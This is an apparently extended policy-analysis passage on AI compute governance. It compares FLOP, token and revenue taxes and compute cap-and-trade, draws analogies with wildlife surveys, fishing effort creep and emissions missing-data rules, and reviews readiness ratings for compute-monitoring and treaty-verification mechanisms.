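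Congress has considered several other bases. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes proposals that range from a token tax to an excise on data centres' energy use. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10% excise tax on data centres' gross revenue, and Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a similar tax without setting a rate. Wyden's version would charge more for data centres that the largest cloud companies use. None of these proposals was law by late November 2026, but Wyden will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee in 2027. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) considers Congress more likely to remove existing tax breaks than to pass Wyden's full draft.

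Revenue is easier to verify than FLOP, but it is a poor guide to what a company can afford. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that even a "low single-digit rate" could push a data centre's total taxes above its profits in some places. For instance, a data centre with $100 million in revenue and $4 million in profit would lose three-quarters of its profit to a 3% revenue tax. Such a tax would also miss a developer's use of its own chips, which involves no sale, unless the law assigned that use a price.

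### Taxing tokens instead of FLOP

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax because AI companies already bill by the token. At a rate of 10%, a company would pay 10 cents in tax for every dollar it charged. The tax would go to the customer's country, so countries without AI companies or data centres would also receive revenue. Like Korinek and Lockwood, Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses that use AI to provide other services.

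Irwin and colleagues expect some AI companies to report fewer tokens than they sold, and propose three stages of checks. Compute providers would first try to verify the number of tokens without seeing inside the model. If that failed, the authorities would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generated its output. They concede that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so only the most intrusive stage would work today. This seems inconsistent with the "high" rating they give the token tax for auditability.

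Tokens are also an awkward unit to tax. The same sentence can contain more or fewer tokens depending on the language and how a model divides up text, and some models produce reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. A percentage tax on the price depends less on these details, because the authorities can start from ordinary sales records. They would still have to decide how much of a subscription's price was for AI when a company bundled AI with other software.

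Irwin and colleagues call a FLOP tax one of the most serious alternatives to a token tax. They accept that it may be easier to audit, but object mainly that FLOP don't track economic value. If a company improves its model so that it writes the same website with half the computation, the company pays half as much FLOP tax, although the website is worth just as much to the customer. The token tax stays the same if the number of tokens and their price don't change.

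This is a good argument against using FLOP to tax the value of AI services. It is weaker against a tax meant to reduce energy use, because users of more efficient models should pay less under such a tax. A token tax also cannot replace a levy on training, since it mainly applies to inference. Irwin and colleagues would also consider combining token and FLOP taxes.

### Trading the right to compute

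Under a cap-and-trade system, a government hands out a limited number of allowances, and companies that need fewer can sell the rest to companies that need more. *AI Cap-and-Trade* applies this idea, borrowed from emissions trading, to computation. It describes two common ways to distribute free allowances. One is to base them on past use:

$$A_i = \gamma \times H_i$$

Here $H_i$ is company $i$'s past compute use and $\gamma$ is a fraction below one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a developer that used $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for training would receive allowances for $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Allocating allowances this way would suit training badly, because the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. A new company would receive no allowances, while established companies could sell any they didn't need.

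The other way to set a company's allowance is to multiply its output by a benchmark for the compute each unit of output should take. For inference, the benchmark might be $10^{12}$ FLOP per token. Two companies that each produced $10^{14}$ tokens would each receive an allowance of $10^{26}$ FLOP. If one used only $0.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, it could sell the rest to the other, which could then use $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. But companies could earn more allowances by making their models' answers longer, so the measure of output would need to be chosen carefully.

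Training has no obvious unit of output, since one run produces one model and no two models are alike. The paper's scheme applies to deployment, and the paper proves within its own model that the scheme would reduce the computation used there. It favours such incentives over the data-centre electricity tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour proposed by Hebous and Vernon-Lin, arguing that the tax would unfairly penalise data centres that run on clean energy. Trading allowances would still depend on accurate counts of computation. A company that understated its use could sell allowances it should have used itself, and the buyer could do more computation than the cap allowed.

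### Revenue, harm and delay

The best tax base depends on the purpose of the tax. For raising revenue, Korinek and Lockwood's argument favours taxing final services. A levy on training runs would have few payers and raise little. In 2025, Erben and colleagues' lowest projection had 25 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP. If each took $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the hypothetical levy would raise $100 million in total, a sixth of what Virginia aims to collect every year.

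That would still be plenty to fund an oversight agency. Faivre and Cen report that the 2026 US budget gave at least $55 million to AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At a tenth of the invented rate, the 25 runs would raise $10 million. Doubling the count for the example run would cost its developer an extra $400,000, so errors would matter much less.

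A tax meant to correct a harm should ideally charge developers the cost that each additional unit of activity imposes on others. Faivre and Cen add that the tax base should be something the taxpayer can reduce. If the harm is strain on power grids, electricity use is a natural choice. If the problem is that utilities can't predict demand, taxing data centres on the capacity they reserve would give them a reason to make their demand steadier. Even a well-metered base can be an imperfect measure of harm, because using a litre of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one.

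The dangers of frontier models are much harder to price. Nobody knows how much expected harm another $10^{18}$ FLOP of training causes. Faivre and Cen think it makes sense to tax early in the supply chain when a harm comes from training a large model at all. But they call compute cut-offs brittle and suggest taxing unusually high profits instead. Such a tax would raise money from the largest developers without giving them a reason to train safer models.

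Training FLOP or chip-hours are the natural base for a levy meant to slow AI development. Albrecht quotes the economist Simon Johnson, who calls a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". The hypothetical levy would do little to slow development, though, because it would raise the cost of $10^{25}$ FLOP only from $7 million to $8 million. Since the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year, the total, including the levy, would fall back to $7 million in about six months.

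The rate would have to be $0.70 per $10^{18}$ FLOP to double the cost of computation. The example run would then owe $28 million, all of which a developer could save by training abroad. Overcounting the run's compute by a factor of two would add another $28 million. A levy on training compute is thus best suited to slowing development, but that purpose would also require the highest rates and the most accurate counts.

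### The economic case against a compute tax

Albrecht's central objection rests on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a government should tax what people consume rather than the inputs used to produce it. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it would make all of these more expensive. Albrecht adds that data centres are capital, and that taxing capital that can easily move elsewhere lowers workers' wages.

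Korinek and Lockwood largely agree about revenue. But they also describe an argument for taxing technologies that replace workers, and this argument applies to compute and tokens too. If governments can't easily compensate people who lose income, it may be worth accepting some inefficiency to steer companies towards technology that makes workers more productive. This argument works only while labour still has substantial value. It also supports a tax on automation more than a tax on training, since companies may use the same model to replace workers or to help them.

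Albrecht also suggests that compute may deserve a subsidy, because companies that make or use it can create knowledge that benefits others. He doubts that anyone could design such a subsidy well, and he is wary of arguments that rely on hard-to-measure benefits or harms. The same doubt applies to a levy based on a training run's expected harm.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, makes four objections in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. One is that a tax would slow productivity growth, which official projections put at only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with rates that often exceeded 3% in the 1960s. This is a serious objection if the tax covers the use of AI throughout the economy, but a low levy on a few dozen training runs would have a much smaller effect.

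ITIF also expects investment to move to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Irwin and colleagues accept that evidence on how innovative companies respond to taxes is a considerable challenge. They suggest exempting smaller companies and phasing the tax in only once AI profits become very large. Their token tax would also depend on where customers are, which is a protection against relocation that a training-run levy would lack.

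Virginia's tax on data centres is an early test of how readily the industry moves. Technology companies had long defended their tax breaks there by threatening to leave, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The threat became less effective once other states began considering restrictions too. The tax has not been in force long enough to show whether companies will build elsewhere, and a training run is easier to move than a data centre.

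ITIF's other two objections are to the reasons people give for a tax, and they don't apply to a levy that pays for oversight. ITIF calculates that labour's share of national income, now about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. That share has fallen by only about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. However, revenue can fall behind what a government needs to spend without declining, and past trends are weak evidence if AI changes the labour market. ITIF also considers mass unemployment very unlikely, because at most about 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation.

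Supporters such as Faivre and Cen also note that companies already file taxes, governments already audit them, and Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. These practical advantages are greatest for tax bases such as revenue, electricity and cloud spending, which invoices already record. Before charging a FLOP levy, tax authorities would need a way to audit the FLOP count.

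Albrecht would rather fix an imbalance in existing taxes. He cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who points out that a US company with 1,000 workers pays more tax, including payroll taxes, than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Narrowing that gap would reduce the incentive to automate, and tax authorities could do it with the payroll records and company accounts they already have.

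## How does measuring compute compare with ecological monitoring?

Environmental agencies have long made rules about things they cannot fully measure, such as toads in a wetland, fish in the sea or fertiliser in a river. Their methods for handling missing data and proxies that change over time are useful for compute governance.

Two of the parallels with computing come from published work. *AI Cap-and-Trade* uses emissions trading as the model for its limits on AI computation. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, compares improvements in fishing technology with Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would double every one to two years. The other parallels below, with wildlife surveys, limits on fishing, rules for missing pollution data, and farm runoff, do not come from published work.

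### Wildlife surveys

If a surveyor hears no toads at a pond, there may be none, or the toads may have been quiet that night. Counting only the ponds where someone heard a toad therefore underestimates how many ponds have toads. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, correct for this with repeated visits to each site. They use the pattern of hits and misses to estimate how often a visit fails to detect animals that are there.

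Let $\psi$ be the probability that a site is occupied, and $p$ the probability that one visit detects the species if it is present. If surveyors visit a pond five times and hear toads only on the second and fourth visits, the probability of that record is

$$\psi(1-p)\,p\,(1-p)\,p\,(1-p).$$

If they never hear a toad, either the toads were there and all five visits missed them, or there were no toads:

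$$\psi(1-p)^5 + (1-\psi).$$

Statisticians multiply these probabilities across all the sites and find the values of $\psi$ and $p$ that make the actual records most likely.

Suppose surveyors visit 100 ponds three times each. They hear toads on all three visits at 5 ponds, on two visits at 15 and on one visit at another 15. At the remaining 65 they hear nothing. They detected toads 60 times at the 35 ponds, or about 1.7 times per pond, which is what the model predicts if $p$ is 0.5. They would then miss the toads at an occupied pond on all three visits with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. So the 35 ponds are 87.5% of the occupied ones, and the estimated total is $35 / 0.875 = 40$. The surveyors can therefore estimate that they missed toads at about five ponds, but they can't tell which ponds those are.

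MacKenzie and colleagues applied the method to records from 29 wetlands near Washington and Baltimore, where volunteers had listened for three minutes at a time after sunset. The volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the sites, but MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that toads were present at 49%. For spring peepers, a kind of frog, the correction raised the figure only from 83% to 85%. The toad estimate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 74%.

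In simulations, the method worked well when each visit had at least a 30% chance of detecting the species and surveyors made at least five visits. When surveyors missed 20% of the planned visits at random, the standard error rose by only 11% on average. But the method assumes that no site gains or loses the species during the survey, that surveyors never report a species that is absent, and that detections at different sites are independent.

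### Why biodiversity has no common unit

An occupancy estimate describes one species. MacKenzie and colleagues recommend it for large monitoring programmes only if the share of occupied sites is an adequate measure for the programme's aims. Biodiversity also includes how many species live in a place, how rare they are and how healthy their habitat is, and there is no agreed way to convert one measure into another.

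Credit schemes, in which a company pays for habitat in one place to make up for damage in another, have to choose a biodiversity index, and that choice can determine whether a trade counts as a gain or a loss. Suppose a builder destroys a pond with three rare amphibian species and pays for a meadow with 40 common plant species. The trade is a gain of 37 if the index counts all species, but a loss of three if it counts only rare ones. Once the scheme has chosen an index, companies have a reason to look for projects that score well on it cheaply.

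Compute has a common unit, the FLOP, but people don't always apply it consistently. *AI Cap-and-Trade* gives the peak speed of an H100 as 133.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The European Commission uses 989 trillion, more than seven times as much. The lower figure appears to leave out the parts of the chip designed for the large matrix multiplications that make up most AI work. A trading scheme could settle this by publishing a table of chip speeds.

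A regulator could not use a table of chip speeds to determine whether two companies' FLOP are equally dangerous. If a chatbot company sells an allowance of $10^{24}$ FLOP to a company designing proteins, the total computation stays the same, but the risk may change. Emissions trading schemes can already adjust for differences between companies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes an "assistance factor" that gives a company more free allowances if, for instance, it uses hydropower. A scheme designed for safety would need a similar factor for how dangerous each model is, but nobody knows how to calculate one.

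### Fishing effort

A government can limit either how much fish boats catch or how much fishing they do, known as effort. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* calculates a fleet's effort as

$$\text{effort} = \text{engine power} \times \text{days at sea} \times \text{share of the fleet that is active}.$$

This is very similar to the hardware method for estimating training compute, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and utilisation. Utilisation is the weak point in both. Data on how much of the fleet was active existed for only about a quarter of countries, so the database uses the average of 72% for the rest, much as an outside analyst assumes a typical utilisation for chips.

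Satellites can supply some of the missing information. Many ships carry transponders that broadcast their position. These were introduced in the 1990s to prevent collisions, and satellites have picked up their signals since 2009. Hoyle reports that about 71% of large fishing vessels used the system in 2014. In an area north of Madagascar in late 2019, 65% of longliners, which fish with thousands of baited hooks on a single line, were broadcasting. Some crews falsify their position or turn the transponder off. This can be innocent, as boats in parts of the Indian Ocean probably turn theirs off to avoid pirates.

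Even with perfect tracking, a day at sea doesn't always catch the same amount of fish. Fisheries scientists write the catch as

$$C = q \times E \times D,$$

where $E$ is effort, $D$ is the density of fish and $q$ is "catchability", the proportion of the stock that one unit of effort removes. Better sonar, nets and navigation raise $q$. Scientists call this effort creep. If $q$ rises by half while the fish stock falls by a third, boats catch as much per day as before, and the stock appears healthy.

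A limit on effort therefore becomes weaker every year. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, give the correction:

$$E_{\text{limit}}(t) = \frac{F}{q(t)},$$

where $F$ is the share of the fish that the government is willing to let boats remove in a given time. If catchability doubles, the permitted effort has to halve. A limit on the catch doesn't need this correction, because a tonne of fish is a tonne whichever boat lands it. In these terms, a compute threshold is a limit on effort. The nearest thing to a limit on the catch would be a rule based on what a finished model can do.

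### How fast is effort creep?

In 2019, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed 51 estimates of effort creep. The University of British Columbia, where they work, gives the average as 2% a year, enough to double a fleet's fishing power in 35 years. Hoyle says most of the estimates were between 2% and 4%. Rousseau, Watson and colleagues assumed 2.6% a year, the figure used below, for the world's fleets in *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources* (2019). This is within the range Palomares and Pauly found, but it isn't their average.

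Other estimates differ considerably. The fishing activity database gives an average of 3.5% a year, with only 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones. The length of the study also matters. Palomares and Pauly fitted the equation

$$\text{annual creep (\%)} = 13.8 \times (\text{years studied})^{-0.511},$$

which gives 4.3% for a ten-year study and 1.3% for a hundred-year one. They think this is because researchers often publish short studies to correct for an effective new technology. Hoyle adds that long studies probably underestimate creep, since they tend to leave out equipment added to existing boats and the knowledge that crews build up.

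In a study of Australian prawn trawlers, installing GPS raised a boat's fishing power by 4%. With a plotter as well, which displays the boat's position on a chart, the gain over boats with neither device was 7% in the first year, 9% in the second and 12% in the third. The equipment had not changed in those years, but the crews had become better at using it. AI developers likewise find better ways to use models they have already trained.

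Experts also disagree about which rate of effort creep to use. In 2020 a working group of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission could not agree on how to include effort creep in its assessment of skipjack tuna. Hoyle recommends calculating the state of a stock under several rates, from low to high, and says that zero is rarely plausible.

### Meters on chimneys

Air pollution from a power station is much easier to measure, because it leaves through a chimney. The US Acid Rain Program limits emissions to reduce the damage from acid rain, as EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (1995) explains. The Code of Federal Regulations requires plants in the programme to continuously monitor gases such as sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas up the chimney.

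Meters sometimes break down, and a plant that could report zero for those hours would have a reason to let them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* prevents this by requiring the operator to fill each gap with an estimate. The estimate becomes harsher as the gaps get longer and the meter less reliable. For sulphur dioxide, the rules are:

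| Share of hours with valid readings | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | Over 24 hours: that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | Over 8 hours: that average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
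| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | The plant's maximum potential concentration | The same |

Suppose a reliable meter reads 400 parts per million just before it fails and 420 when it starts working again. If the gap lasts 20 hours, the operator reports the average, 410, for each missing hour. If the gap lasts 30 hours, and a tenth of the last 720 readings were above 550, the operator has to report 550 for all 30. Repairing the meter promptly is therefore usually cheaper than leaving it broken.

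An honest operator can avoid the harshest estimates. Readings from a certified backup monitor count as if they came from the main one. A plant with equipment that removes sulphur dioxide can also use a lower estimate for a gap in the readings if it shows that the equipment was working properly at the time.

For some oxygen readings, the rule is reversed and the operator has to use a low value. Less oxygen in the chimney gas implies that the plant burned more fuel, so a low reading counts against the operator.

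### Farm runoff

Fertiliser reaches a river from many fields, mostly without passing through a pipe. An inspector can measure the pollution in the river but can't easily tell how much came from each farm.

In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed basing the charge on the total nitrogen measured in the river. Suppose five farms drain into it and the rate is $1,000 for each tonne above a limit. If the river is 20 tonnes over, each farm pays $20,000. A farm that cuts its runoff by a tonne saves $1,000, as it would if its own runoff were metered and charged at that rate. But the five farms pay $100,000 in total for 20 tonnes, and a careful farmer pays for the runoff of careless neighbours.

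Chip smuggling poses a similar problem, because national import totals don't show which company diverted the chips. The US export rule of November 2026 likewise puts part of the burden on a whole group of buyers.

Charging the group for each missing chip would require a much better count of the missing chips. A charge of $1,000 per H100-equivalent would produce a bill of $290 million to $1.6 billion, based on Epoch AI's range for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Nobody has a measurement of smuggled chips comparable to sampling a river directly.

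### Comparing the measurements

The table sets these cases beside the two main things a compute regulator might measure, the whereabouts of chips and the compute of training runs:

| | Wildlife survey | Fishing effort | Chimney meters | Chip location | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full count or sample?** | Sample | Partial count, with assumptions for the rest | Every chimney covered | Full count intended, partial today | Every run above the threshold |
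| **Size of error** | An estimate of 49% could be 24% to 74% | Average creep of 1.4% to 5% a year, depending on the fleet | Missing hours overestimated on purpose | 10 to 1,000 km | The two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average |
| **Meaning of a missing reading** | Species absent, or missed | Crew avoiding pirates, or hiding | Meter failed at a known plant | Chip stored, broken, isolated or smuggled | Gap in the records, or an undeclared run |
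| **Drift of the proxy** | Detection may vary with temperature | A few per cent a year | None, if the aim is to limit tonnes | None for location | Roughly threefold a year |
| **Independent outcome data** | More intensive surveys | Research surveys, where they exist | Acidity of rain and lakes | Physical inspections | Capability tests, which are imperfect |
| **Does the measured party gain by misreporting?** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it diverts chips | Yes, near a threshold or under a levy |

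Counting a training run's compute from the developer's own records is fairly accurate by the standards of ecological monitoring. The two methods differ by less than the uncertainty in the toad survey's estimate of occupied ponds. But measuring compute is much more vulnerable to drift and to people hiding what the regulator wants to measure.

### Searches that find nothing

Repeat visits could improve chip tracking. Suppose that each honest, working chip replies to 90% of location checks, and that failures are independent. Of 100,000 such chips, about 10,000 will miss a single check, but only about 100 will miss three in a row. If 1,000 chips have missed three in a row, bad connections would explain only about 100 of them. This calculation doesn't hold if failures aren't independent. For example, a chip in storage will miss every check until someone installs it.

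The method is less useful for finding hidden data centres. Suppose that 40 of 100 industrial sites contain a large AI cluster. At 20 of them the owners hide nothing, and an analyst has a 50% chance of recognising the cluster in each satellite image. At the other 20 the owners have concealed the cooling equipment, so the chance is zero. After three images, the analyst will have found about 17 or 18 clusters. The occupancy model will correct this to 20, half the true number. Taking more images won't help, because a perfectly hidden cluster leaves the same record as an empty site.

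The basic occupancy model assumes that surveyors never report an animal that isn't there, but power meters on buildings can give false alarms. If these alarms were independent and occurred at the simulated rate of 1% per recording, about 95% of sites with no training run would have at least one a day. Treating a single alarm as proof of training would then make nearly every site appear to have a training run.

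MacKenzie and colleagues base their model on mark–recapture, a way of estimating the size of an animal population without seeing every animal. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then later count the marked animals in a second catch. If they mark 50 fish and 10 of the next 40 they catch are marked, the population is about $50 \times 40 / 10 = 200$.

Investigators could apply the same calculation to two lists of smuggling schemes. If prosecutors knew of eight schemes, journalists knew of six and four were on both lists, the estimated total would be $8 \times 6 / 4 = 12$. But journalists often learn about smuggling from court cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If independent lists of the same lengths had shared only two schemes, the estimate would have been 24. The method also misses schemes that neither group could discover.

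### How quickly the proxy drifts

Effort creep of 2.6% a year compounds to about 14% over five years, since $1.026^5 \approx 1.14$. If better algorithms triple what developers can do with the same compute each year, which is within the range of published estimates, the gain over five years is $3^5 = 243$-fold. A capability that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP at the start would then take about $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

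At these rates, compute drifts by 14% in about six weeks, while a fishery would take more than 200 years to drift 243-fold. A review every five years may be enough for a limit on fishing days, but even a review every six months would allow a drift of 73% between reviews for a compute threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability.

Uncertainty about the rate is also much more serious for compute. The rates for industrial and small-scale fleets, 1.4% and 5%, produce results that differ by only 19% after five years. Estimates of algorithmic progress of 2.5-fold and sixfold a year produce results that differ by a factor of 80 over the same period. Hoyle's advice to calculate the outcome under several rates is sensible in a fishery, where the results may be close enough to support one decision. For a compute threshold, the same calculation could give anything from $10^{23}$ FLOP to little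 more than $10^{21}$.

A government could in principle stop the drift by banning new technology. Hoyle cites a study of Dutch herring fishing from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, which found almost no innovation for more than 300 years because the law prevented it. Such a ban would be harder to enforce for AI, because a better training method may be a few lines of code, which inspectors can't see as easily as a new kind of net.

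### Recalibrating

*Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* (Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example of how to correct for drift. Norwegian catch records suggested that lobster numbers fell by 70% between 1928 and 2019. The researchers fished with both old and modern traps to measure how much traps had improved. After correcting for this, they estimated a 92% decline. The uncorrected records therefore overstated the remaining population almost fourfold, although the error grew by only about 1.5% a year.

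The equivalent for AI is to train comparable models with old and new methods, but this is less useful to a regulator because a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of how dangerous a model is. Lobsters in a trap are a direct sample of the population that fishery managers want to protect.

Fisheries often lack good outcome data too. The best check is to compare commercial catch rates with a research survey. This comparison can capture every source of improvement at once, but Hoyle notes that most tuna fisheries managed by international bodies have no such survey. Where surveys exist, their results and the catch rates can vary so much that a trend is hard to see. A cheaper method compares old boats with the new ones that replace them, but it misses equipment added to boats already in the fleet. In the western Pacific, it gave estimates of creep from about 0.4% to 1.4% a year. A regulator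 who measured AI progress only by comparing new pre-training runs would likewise miss gains from later phases of training, which now account for much of the improvement.

Hoyle also distinguishes creep from "hyperstability", in which catch rates stay high as a stock shrinks, for example because the remaining fish gather where boats can find them. If the catch rate varies with the square root of the number of fish, a stock can fall by 75% while the catch rate falls by only half. Correcting for better equipment isn't enough in such a fishery, because the catch rate still isn't proportional to the number of fish. Compute has this problem too, because doubling training compute doesn't double what a model can do. A regulator would need to know both how efficient training had become and how much additional compute increased capability.

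### Filling gaps in compute records

The rule for broken chimney meters could be adapted to compute. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Counters on the chips show an average utilisation of 38% for 27 days, then fail for the last three. The 27 days account for about $0.88 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the total depends on what the regulator assumes about the rest:

| Assumed utilisation in the missing three days | Total |
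|---|---|
| 0%, as if the chips were idle | $0.88 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| 38%, the average | $0.97 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| 55%, if that was the 95th percentile | $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| 100%, the maximum possible | $1.13 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

The first two assumptions put the model below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the last two put it above. A developer near the threshold would therefore have good reason to keep its counters working. It could also keep a second record, such as a cloud provider's readings, which would serve the same purpose as a certified backup monitor.

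The incentive to avoid gaps in the data would be weaker for other developers. A power station needs allowances for every tonne it emits, so it pays more whenever the regulator overestimates its emissions for a missing hour. A developer whose model is already at $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP has the same duties whatever the regulator assumes about three missing days. The rule would work better with a levy, because any overestimate would raise the developer's bill.

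The rule for filling gaps in chimney readings works because the plant is on record and its meter is supposed to send a reading every hour. The rule can't be applied to an undeclared cluster, which has no meter and therefore no expected readings.

If a chip missed a location check, the equivalent harsh assumption would be that it had reached a restricted country. That would be unfair if the chip were in a warehouse, so the owner could have a chance to show it to an inspector, just as a plant can prove that its pollution controls were working.

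### Where the comparison fails

AI developers, like fishing crews and power companies, can change their behaviour when they know they are being monitored, whereas toads don't know that anyone is counting them. Developers may also have reasons to misreport in both directions, exaggerating their computing power to investors and understating it to a regulator. Taking many readings might average out the effect of a quiet night on a toad count, but it doesn't average out errors caused by deliberate concealment.

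Fish and sulphur dioxide also differ from AI models in how harm builds up. An inspector who misses 5% of a country's sulphur dioxide may underestimate the damage by roughly 5%. But if a regulator misses one of the 20 most advanced models, also 5%, that model could be the most dangerous one. An estimate that one model is missing would be useful, but the regulator would still have to find it before applying any safety rules to its developer.

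Chip tracking resembles ecological monitoring because it involves thousands of similar chips, and no single one matters much. A customs agency that knew 3% of exported chips had disappeared could judge whether its controls were working, even if it couldn't name the smugglers. To prosecute anyone, it would still need to trace particular chips.

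## Which instruments does the governance literature judge feasible, and in which settings?

A government can order companies in its own country to hand over their records and fine them if the records are false. It has no such power over a rival state, which may also have laboratories capable of altering its own chips. The same mechanism can therefore be good enough for domestic law but far too weak for a treaty. Ansari's April 2026 review assesses how ready each mechanism is and which of these settings it suits.

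### Ansari's readiness ratings

Ansari read the compute governance literature from 2022 to 2026, along with engineering work on chip security, and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. He adapted his four-step scale from "technology readiness levels", which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to practical use:

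| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls, duties to report training runs |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | On-chip metering, verifiable training records, hardware off-switches |
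| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments have signed it off |

Where published sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Some mechanisms have two ratings because they come in different versions. For example, location checks are near-term if they rely on software, but require R&D if the hardware also has to resist tampering.

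He then judged how well each mechanism would suit four settings:

| Setting | Mechanisms that suit it best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | Cloud records, customer checks, workload classification, confidential computing, compute licences | No reach abroad, and little over chips outside the cloud |
| Agreement between two states | Location checks, remote attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment | Neither side fully trusts the other |
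| Treaty with an inspection body | On-chip metering, verifiable training records, guarantee processors, off-switches, physical inspections, supply-chain controls | Most of the hardware exists only as designs |
| Industry self-regulation | Cloud records, confidential computing, cloud access controls, companies' own licensing policies | Nobody can compel companies to redesign chips or work together |

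Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. Physical inspections are an exception, because they suit a treaty well and inspectors could start them now. A treaty body could therefore count declared chips long before it could measure what they compute.

The review does not assess the feasibility of a levy, because none of its 20 mechanisms is one. However, on-chip metering would supply the independent count of FLOP that a FLOP levy lacks.

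### Would the hardware arrive in time?

Ansari's timetable for on-chip mechanisms, 18 months to 4 years of development and about 4 more of deployment, comes from Aarne and colleagues.

Governments can most easily require new chip features while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this leverage could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in an optimistic one. Even if development began at the start of 2027, chips with the new features would probably become widespread too late in the pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic scenario, they would probably become widespread roughly one to four years before the leverage eroded.

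Both sides of this comparison are rough estimates. Ansari presents 2032 and 2036 as scenarios and doesn't calculate them from data on chip factories. He also applies the same development estimate to all four of his research priorities, including verifiable training records, which may depend more on software than on new circuits.

### How reliable are the ratings?

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work. Ansari didn't build or test any of the mechanisms, or have a panel of engineers score them independently. He acknowledges that chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made progress they haven't published. He also doesn't assess what the mechanisms would cost or which governments or companies would support them.

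Ansari's review isn't entirely consistent about confidential computing. He says it needs more R&D before regulators could rely on it for AI chips, partly because the versions he reviewed didn't support jobs spread over several GPUs. Yet he lists it among the domestic mechanisms he calls deployable or near-term.

Ratings like these also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Ansari considered software location checks near-term, and by the end of November Nvidia's tool covered more than 100,000 chips. But his caution about workload classification looks justified. He rated it deployable only where customers cooperate, and in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments its accuracy fell sharply on the hardest disguised jobs.

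### What could governments do at home?

Researchers agree most about domestic law. Ansari thinks cloud records, customer checks and the power to suspend access are enough to run reporting and licensing schemes like the EU's. Sastry and colleagues also list reports from developers and cloud providers among their main options, though the nineteen authors differ on which options they would support.

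This agreement covers who should report and who can check the reports, but leaves open whether training compute is still a good enough proxy for risk to use as the threshold.

Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that depend on mechanisms still in development, because nobody could enforce those laws. He recommends funding the research first and meanwhile agreeing on common standards for registries and customer checks. Heim and colleagues suggest finance as a model for this, since countries already adopt shared rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Such an arrangement doesn't need a treaty, but when a developer owns its data centre, there is no intermediary like a bank to report on it.

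### What a treaty would have to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, divide the verification of a treaty into four claims:

- Developers used their declared compute in the way they said.
- Those declared uses followed the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- No large cluster is missing from the declarations.

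A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever claim was easiest to fake. Suppose inspectors would detect a false training record 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time. The state would build a hidden cluster and have a 70% chance of escaping detection, even with better meters on its declared chips.

Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of AI chips running for several months. For scale, 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in three months, slightly more than the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest that a practical scheme might cover only much larger clusters, perhaps with hundreds of thousands of chips. Such a scheme would intrude on fewer companies but would miss dangerous uses that need little compute.

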